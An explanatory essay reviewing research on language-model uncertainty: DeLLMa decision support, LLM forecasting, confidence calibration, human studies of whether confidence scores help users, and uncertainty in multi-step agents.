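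That farmer might be more risk-averse than the model. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fairly stable risk profiles in models, some conservative and others aggressive. If these profiles affect the rankings, two users with different attitudes to risk could get the same advice, and one user could get different advice after switching models. DeLLMa would work better for individuals if it asked them to rank a few outcomes.

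### Better forecasts in 2026

DeLLMa's forecasting step is easy to replace, and Liu and colleagues planned to improve it with search and other tools. Others have since built much stronger forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) combines news searches with a supervisor that reconciles conflicting forecasts, and corrects statistically for the models' biases.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), a model searched for evidence in up to ten steps, updating a probability and a written summary of the evidence for and against at each step. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and several runs averaged, the system scored 3.4 points higher than a baseline of market prices and historical frequencies, on a 100-point scale where always answering 50% scores 50. The gain was clear on questions about data such as economic series. On questions with a prediction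 market, the system had access to the market price, and its lead over that price was not statistically significant.

Murphy also tried asking the model how well each piece of evidence fitted each outcome, then calculating the new probability with Bayes' rule. This was less accurate than letting the model revise its estimate directly. Recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts afterwards did not clearly improve them either, although an earlier trial with another model showed small gains. Adding formal mathematics to a model's judgments can help, as it seems to in DeLLMa, but each added step needs to be tested separately.

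These backtests used questions whose answers were already known, so later information may have leaked in. Murphy filtered the searches by date, but an audit still flagged 1.5% of the retained results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that top human forecasters still beat individual bots in live contests as of May 2026, although the bots were steadily improving.

DeLLMa could also improve its fixed scores for words like "likely". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to whole phrases. A model might give "urgent review" 45% and "immediate escalation" 15% with one prompt, then 20% and 40% with another. The most probable phrase changes, but both phrases mean that the patient needs urgent attention, and their total is 60% both times. Dixon's method groups such phrases and uses separate examples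 to learn what the total implies about the real probability, which could be 51% instead of 60%.

In tests with two models, these estimates were better than the confidence figures the models wrote out. They changed little when Dixon reworded the evidence but could shift when its order changed. DeLLMa should therefore fit the value of "very likely" to cases with known outcomes instead of assuming it is 6 points.

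Neiswanger does not appear to have published a follow-up to DeLLMa. The DeLLMa slides by Liu and colleagues mention work on airport scheduling, news recommendation and medical decisions, and a plan to train small models on DeLLMa's outputs. Neiswanger's paper in *USC at ICLR 2026* (Tang, 2026) is instead about how language models memorise their training data.

### Choosing which preferences to collect

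Uncertainty can also guide decisions about training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers often show people two answers from a model, ask which is better and train the model on their choices. These judgments are expensive, and dblp lists two papers Neiswanger co-wrote on collecting them more efficiently: *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Active Exploration* (2023) and *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (2025). Both belong to active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label.

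Choosing which pairs of answers to ask people to compare resembles Neiswanger's earlier work on choosing expensive experiments. If a system already gives a 95% probability that a person will prefer one answer, asking that person will usually add little information. Asking about a pair rated 50–50 may add more, but only if the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data could reduce it. If the two answers are equally good, people choose almost at random, and another judgment is mostly noise.

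The 2025 paper borrows the Sharpe ratio from finance, where it is an investment's average return above a safe rate, divided by how much the return varies. By analogy, a developer with a limited budget would favour comparisons whose expected benefit is large relative to the risk that the answer is of little use.

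## Does a calibrated confidence score help the person relying on the model?

DeLLMa passes a model's uncertainty to a program, which always uses it in the same way, but people may ignore a confidence score, misread it or trust it too much. In their 2025 position paper, Devic and colleagues argue that researchers who design these scores rarely find out whether the scores help anyone.

The group reviewed 40 papers on methods for telling users when to trust a language model, along with the 22 benchmarks (standard test sets) that at least two of the papers used. They want to see uplift, which is how much better people's decisions are with a given kind of AI help than without it. To measure the uplift from a confidence score, researchers need one group that gets the model's advice with the score, another that gets the same advice without it, and a third that gets no advice. According to the appendix,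 at least 34 of the 40 papers have no such study.

### What researchers test instead

The first criticism is that the benchmarks don't resemble the situations in which people use language models. Devic and colleagues checked the benchmarks against four conditions taken from research on AI explanations.

| Condition | Benchmarks that meet it |
|---|---|
| Has a meaningful connection to a real task | 6 of 22 |
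| Also has realistic inputs | 5 of 22 |
| Is challenging for people | 9 of 22 |
| Meets all of the above | 2 of 22 |
| Bad decisions could do harm | 0 of 22 |

TriviaQA, for instance, consists of niche trivia questions whose answers only quiz contestants are likely to need, and they wouldn't be allowed to use a language model. Natural Questions and NQ-Open, the two benchmarks that meet the first three conditions, come from real Google searches. The zero for harm is strict, since two of the benchmarks contain medical questions.

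Fifteen of the 22 are multiple choice, if tasks with a fixed set of labels are included. Real users rarely supply a list of options. Seventeen test factual knowledge or common sense, but factual questions made up only 6.3% of queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

The second criticism is that evaluations cover too few kinds of uncertainty. Only one benchmark, AmbigQA, deliberately includes aleatoric uncertainty. A method could do well on all the others and still fail on cases like the flu diagnosis. Distribution shift gets more attention, but not enough. Of the 19 methods that learn from labelled data, researchers tested only 10 on data unlike the data those methods had learned from.

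The third criticism is that nobody has shown that better scores on the usual calibration measures, such as ECE, lead to better decisions. Devic and colleagues compare these measures with automatic measures of writing quality, which researchers have checked against human judgments. ROUGE, a measure for summaries, agreed with those judgments, which justified using it. BLEU, a measure for translations, sometimes agreed with them poorly, and researchers began looking for replacements. Researchers haven't yet done this kind of check for calibration measures.

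The paper makes eight recommendations. For benchmarks, it recommends going beyond factual questions with fixed options, applying the four conditions, and studying tasks such as planning and summarising, where an answer isn't simply right or wrong. It also recommends that tests include aleatoric uncertainty and, for methods that learn from data, distribution shift. The last three recommendations, which concern people, are to adapt findings from earlier studies of older kinds of AI, find out whether ECE and similar measures predict how well a person and a model do together, and compare ways of presenting uncertainty.

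### When exaggerated confidence helped

In one of those earlier studies, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people did better when the advice was shown with more confidence than was justified. This result seems to contradict the case for calibration.

Participants identified the periods of paintings, the cities in photographs, sarcasm in online comments, and people's income levels from census data. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants moved a slider to show their answer and their confidence, then saw the "AI" advice as a mark on the same slider and could adjust their response. The advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074.

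In the first round, people changed their responses only about half the time. Their final accuracy was between 73.6% and 77.1%, depending on the task, so they would have done better by copying the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model of this behaviour and used it to find a better way to display confidence. The new display kept the recommended answers but moved the confidence well away from 50%. In a second round with 50 people per task, it improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. In a further test with British participants, the gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

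The result makes sense when the adviser is more accurate than the person and the person doesn't listen enough. The advice on paintings was 90% accurate in the second round, so almost anything that made people follow it would have helped. The same exaggeration could make people's answers worse if the adviser were less accurate than they were. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test experts, or people who use a system long enough to learn that it exaggerates. They say the method isn't suitable for practical use.

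It is also somewhat unclear how miscalibrated the new display was, because an ECE of 0.074 doesn't show whether the original advice was overconfident or underconfident. If it was underconfident, part of the exaggeration may have corrected that error.

### Why calibrated advice can fail

Calibration holds only on average. The person has other information about each case, and it may combine badly with the score.

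An invented card game has two equally common piles. The AI can't tell them apart, so it gives the average chance of drawing a red card, 55%. The player sees a small, misleading sample of cards from each pile.

| | Pile A | Pile B |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of red | 70% | 40% |
| AI's confidence in red | 55% | 55% |
| Player's own estimate | 45% | 65% |
| Best guess | red | black |

The best guesses would win 65% of the time on average. But the player would have to guess red when their own estimate is low and black when it is high, which no sensible person would do. Even though the AI is perfectly calibrated, the best sensible strategy is to guess red in both cases, which wins only 55% of the time.

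What the game lacks is alignment. When the AI and the person both become more confident in an outcome, or one does and the other stays the same, the outcome shouldn't become less likely. The maximum alignment error measures the worst violation:

$$\text{MAE} = \max_{h \le h',\; a \le a'} \bigl[P(Y=1 \mid a, h) - P(Y=1 \mid a', h')\bigr]$$

Here $Y=1$ means the outcome happens (the card is red), $a$ and $a'$ are two levels of the AI's confidence, and $h$ and $h'$ are two levels of the person's. In the example, the AI's confidence stays at 55% and the player's rises from 45% to 65%. The chance of red falls from 70% to 40%, so the error is 0.30.

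Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez developed this theory in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). They showed that calibration alone can leave a rational person unable to make the best decisions if that person always trusts higher confidence more. Devic and colleagues describe this as a proof that calibrated models will "always be suboptimal", which overstates the result because a model can be both calibrated and aligned.

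*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) then tested the idea with 703 people playing a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied how misleading the visible cards were. The alignment error was 0.20 in the worst-aligned group and 0.06 in the group with fair samples. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess.

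That comparison is imperfect because the groups differed in the evidence they saw as well as in the alignment of the AI's help. A fourth group provides a cleaner test. It saw the same misleading kind of sample as the worst group, but the researchers adjusted the AI's confidence using data on how earlier players had judged their cards. In the invented game, players who estimate 45% would see 70%, and players who estimate 65% would see 40%. The adjustment cut the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved decisions by only about two points. For players whose first guess was wrong, even that gain was uncertain.

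Alignment therefore seems to matter, but nobody has yet shown that it is easy to add. The system also needs a measure of the person's confidence before it chooses a number to display, and most chatbots don't collect one. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep trying, since perfect alignment makes it possible to learn more efficiently how best to combine the two judgments.

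Another approach doesn't show the person a confidence score. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, an expert proposes a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses, and the AI edits it. The AI uses one threshold to remove options from the set and another to add missing ones. These thresholds limit how often it removes a correct answer and require it to recover some of the correct answers the expert missed. The edited sets outperformed both the expert's sets and the AI's own in tests that included medical decisions from text.

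### Studies with language models

Language models complicate this because people also react to how an answer is worded. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw a geography question and the start of an answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. In every language tested, they relied more on answers with strong wording than on those with weak or moderate wording.

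UC Irvine (2025) reported similar results from a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers. People overestimated how accurate language models were, but they judged accuracy better when the wording of an answer matched the model's confidence. They also trusted longer explanations more, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The best evidence for showing confidence comes from *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026). In the study, 184 people each answered 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answers. The advice was scripted to be right on half the puzzles. When right advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice low confidence, accuracy rose by 20 points. When those labels were reversed, it rose by only 2 points.

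Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels calibrated, but their experiment is closer to a test of discrimination, because the labels helped by separating right advice from wrong. The experiment also shows how people can lose out when the labels fail. Participants whose first answer was wrong rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it when it was labeled "low", but accepted it more often than they rejected it when it was labeled "high".

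*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a less encouraging result, using answers and confidence scores from a real language model, GPT-4o mini. In the study, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight hard medical questions. The model's answer was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could open the links in the model's answer or search the web before they decided.

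The first group saw no information about uncertainty, the second saw a single score for the whole answer, the third saw a score for each reasoning step, and the fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

| Display | Accuracy | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 |
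| Reasoning steps | 64.6% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 |
| Words | 64.8% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Their effects on behaviour were clearer. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often overall. Scores for reasoning steps led people to check less. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%.

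That drop is worrying because anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 50%, and participants needed their own judgment and outside information to do better. People shown detailed scores may have seen them as a substitute for checking, although they weren't significantly less accurate.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about well-calibrated scores. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select answers by the quality of their scores, because they wanted to reproduce what current methods provide. They suggest that overconfident scores may be one reason the displays didn't help. Their result is a good argument against showing users of a medical chatbot whatever confidence score the model produces.

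A relatively well-calibrated confidence score may still not help the person relying on the model. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models had to work out which puzzle piece a vague instruction meant. The probabilities the models wrote out were better calibrated than their raw probabilities. But in a study with 210 people, hedging helped only when it appeared in the right places, and using the models' own uncertainty to decide where to hedge could do more harm than good.

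Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. An explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, 5.70 with an explanation of its verdict, and 5.78 with no explanation. They were more confident when the AI was more certain, but explaining the uncertainty made no measurable difference.

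### Are human studies worth the trouble?

Devic and colleagues argue that early habits can send a field in the wrong direction, so they reject the objection that complex tests can wait while simple benchmarks lay the groundwork. Research on explaining AI decisions, for example, was mostly technical at first, and began to focus on users only after studies showed that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse.

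This is a good reason not to postpone human studies, but benchmarks are still useful for rejecting bad scores. A score with a ROC-AUC of 0.50 can't help anyone find the wrong answers, and researchers can discover that without recruiting participants. They need human studies to find out whether the scores that pass help people.

The other objection is that human studies cost too much and would slow the field down. Devic and colleagues reply that losing users' trust does more harm. Their example is the health software company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It performed poorly in use, partly because of distribution shift, and hospital staff came to distrust it so much that they tried to keep it out of their decisions.

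The example supports the recommendation to test under distribution shift much better than the recommendation to run human studies. A study could reveal the tool's poor performance by comparing its predictions with patient outcomes, without measuring uplift.

A stronger reply would be that many human studies are cheap. Vodrahalli and colleagues spent about $1,350 on participants. Villavicencio and colleagues paid $12 an hour for an average of 23.8 minutes, or about $910 for the 192 people in their analysis. Studies with doctors would cost far more, but few research groups that can train or run language models lack the budget for an online experiment.

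### Neiswanger's own papers

The 2022 comparison that Neiswanger co-wrote has most of the weaknesses that the position paper criticises. All six of its datasets are among the 22 benchmarks and offer a fixed set of answers. It did not test whether the recommended methods helped users. But it did test every model on unfamiliar data, unlike many later papers.

DeLLMa's crop and stock problems are much closer to real decisions, and they contain a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. But nobody measured whether DeLLMa's advice improved people's decisions. Devic and colleagues cite DeLLMa as an example of work on autonomous agents, which puts it outside their criticism. That classification is hard to reconcile with Neiswanger's hope that DeLLMa will help physicians and give individuals better advice, since uplift is the right test for those uses.

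Such a test could give one group of farmers DeLLMa's recommendation alone, a second group the recommendation with its scenarios and likelihood ratings, and a third group no help. If a few of the ratings were clearly wrong, the researchers could also see whether farmers noticed, which would test human auditability directly. Neiswanger does not appear to have published a later paper on how users respond to a model's confidence.

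### Uncertainty in agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as web search. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) review 120 papers and argue that researchers built existing uncertainty methods almost entirely for single questions and answers. These methods don't carry over easily to agents, because a model can be well calibrated at every step and still be poorly calibrated on the whole task.

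Suppose an agent needs 20 steps, reports 95% confidence in each and is right on 95% of them. Any error ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time. If all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs, it succeeds 95% of the time. If every run contains exactly one error, it never succeeds. The confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so a supervisor who sees only those figures can't tell how often the agent will succeed.

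Lin and colleagues examined real runs of up to 50 steps by four models and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence late in the run. A supervisor would therefore need calibration figures for different stages of a task, not just a single overall score.

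Supervisors also need to know whether stepping in would change the result, which Lin and colleagues call the intervention advantage. One run may be almost certain to fail because a website is down, and a supervisor can't fix that. Another may have a better chance of success but depend on a file the agent is about to delete, which a supervisor could prevent. A supervisor with time to check only one should choose the second, even though the first has the lower confidence score.

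Developers could instead let agents decide when to get help, but this depends on agents doubting themselves when they need it. In *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers inserted confident or doubtful language into the reasoning of models that could either answer a problem themselves or hand it to a tool. Doubt led to more use of the tool in all 18 experiments with open-weight models (those that anyone can download), with a median difference of 20.6 points. But whether a model changed its behaviour on a problem was only weakly related to whether it could solve that problem alone. Training an agent to express more doubt could therefore give its supervisors more to check without directing them to its mistakes.
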